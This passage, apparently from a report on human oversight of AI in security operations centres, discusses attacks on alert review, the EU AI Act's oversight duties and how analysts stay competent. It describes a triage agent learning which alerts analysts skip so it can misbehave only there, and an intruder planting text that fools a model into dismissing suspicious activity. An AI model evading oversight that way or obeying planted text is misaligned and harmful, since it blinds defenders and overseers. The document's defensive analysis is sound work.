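Proofs hold up much better because they cover every input in the stated range, including any that an attacker would pick. The attacker has to look for something the proof doesn't cover, such as a larger input or a flaw that doesn't cause a crash.

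Attackers can exploit timing by striking when the AI has just failed and the analysts are out of practice. Gan and Gan add that attackers can use kinds of error that nobody trained for, or make more attempts than people can inspect. An analyst who catches 99% of attempts still has a 63% chance of missing at least one in 100. But that analyst will almost certainly catch the first attempt, so the SOC may be able to stop the rest if it follows up quickly.

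An AI system that worked against its users could have an advantage over an outside attacker. Mitchell and colleagues warn that an agent able to predict what an overseer won't inspect could misbehave only there. A triage agent with access to the SOC's logs could learn which alerts analysts reopen and which summaries they accept within seconds. Random checks help as long as the agent can't predict which alerts will be checked.

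### When human skill is the last independent check

Gaube and colleagues report that many fields regard human oversight as a critical "and perhaps final" safeguard against the risks of AI. They also warn that badly designed oversight creates an illusion of control, in which people are responsible for preventing harm but lack the power to do so.

A security operations center depends entirely on its analysts when every automated check could fail for the same reason, nobody can state the right answer as a rule, and the decision can't wait. Suppose one vendor's model both triages alerts and reviews its own decisions to close them, and an intruder has planted text that fools it into dismissing nighttime activity on an administrator's account. Only a person who opens the raw records and knows what to look for will then catch the intruder.

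Even this analyst may not be fully independent of the AI. Gan and Gan note that a reviewer and a second model can both rely on the same incorrect reference material. If the attacker has added an address to the company's list of approved VPNs, the analyst and both AI systems could clear the alert for the same reason.

A SOC should use delays, simple rules and independent second checkers to reduce the number of decisions of this kind. It can then concentrate practice and testing on those that remain, which takes fewer resources than keeping every analyst able to do everything by hand.

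Bodkin and colleagues are stricter about AI development, holding that AI review cannot replace human understanding until someone makes a strong, evidence-based case that it can do so safely. That is a reasonable standard for a company training a powerful new model, since a flaw in training may be hard to detect and fix. It would be excessive for most reported phishing emails, where an organisation can weigh the harm a missed email could do against the hours needed to catch it.

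### What the EU AI Act requires

The European Union's AI Act requires human oversight of AI systems that it classes as high-risk. Article 14 requires providers to design these systems so that overseers can understand their capabilities and limits, stay aware of automation bias, and override their output. Article 26 requires organisations that use these systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

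Gan and Gan note that the Act doesn't specify how those people stay competent when AI does the routine work, or how anyone checks that they could manage while an automated component is down. Bodkin and colleagues also find the Act vague about the depth of understanding it requires. An employer could appoint a well-trained analyst, have an agent do all the triage for two years, and still cite the original training as evidence of competence. The American rules for reactor operators, by contrast, set minimum hours of practice and require regular tests.

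These duties do not apply yet. The rules for a listed set of high-risk uses take effect on 2 December 2027, and those for AI built into regulated products on 2 August 2028, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline last updated in October 2026. A 2026 amendment postponed both dates, partly because the technical standards were late. It gave the listed uses an extra 16 months and left their human-oversight duties unchanged, according to Mills's *EU AI Act Deadlines Extended to December 2027* (2026). Many SOC tools may fall outside the high-risk category.

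Adding detailed rules on skill would meet resistance. In *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, Raposo (2026) considers the Act's demands on high-risk systems already excessive and calls the amendment's changes "more cosmetic than real".

The unfinished standards may be an easier route. A system that follows them is presumed to comply with the corresponding legal requirements, so companies have a strong reason to adopt them. By October 2026 the standards bodies had published only one, on quality management, so they could still use the others to recommend that organisations periodically test their overseers without the AI.
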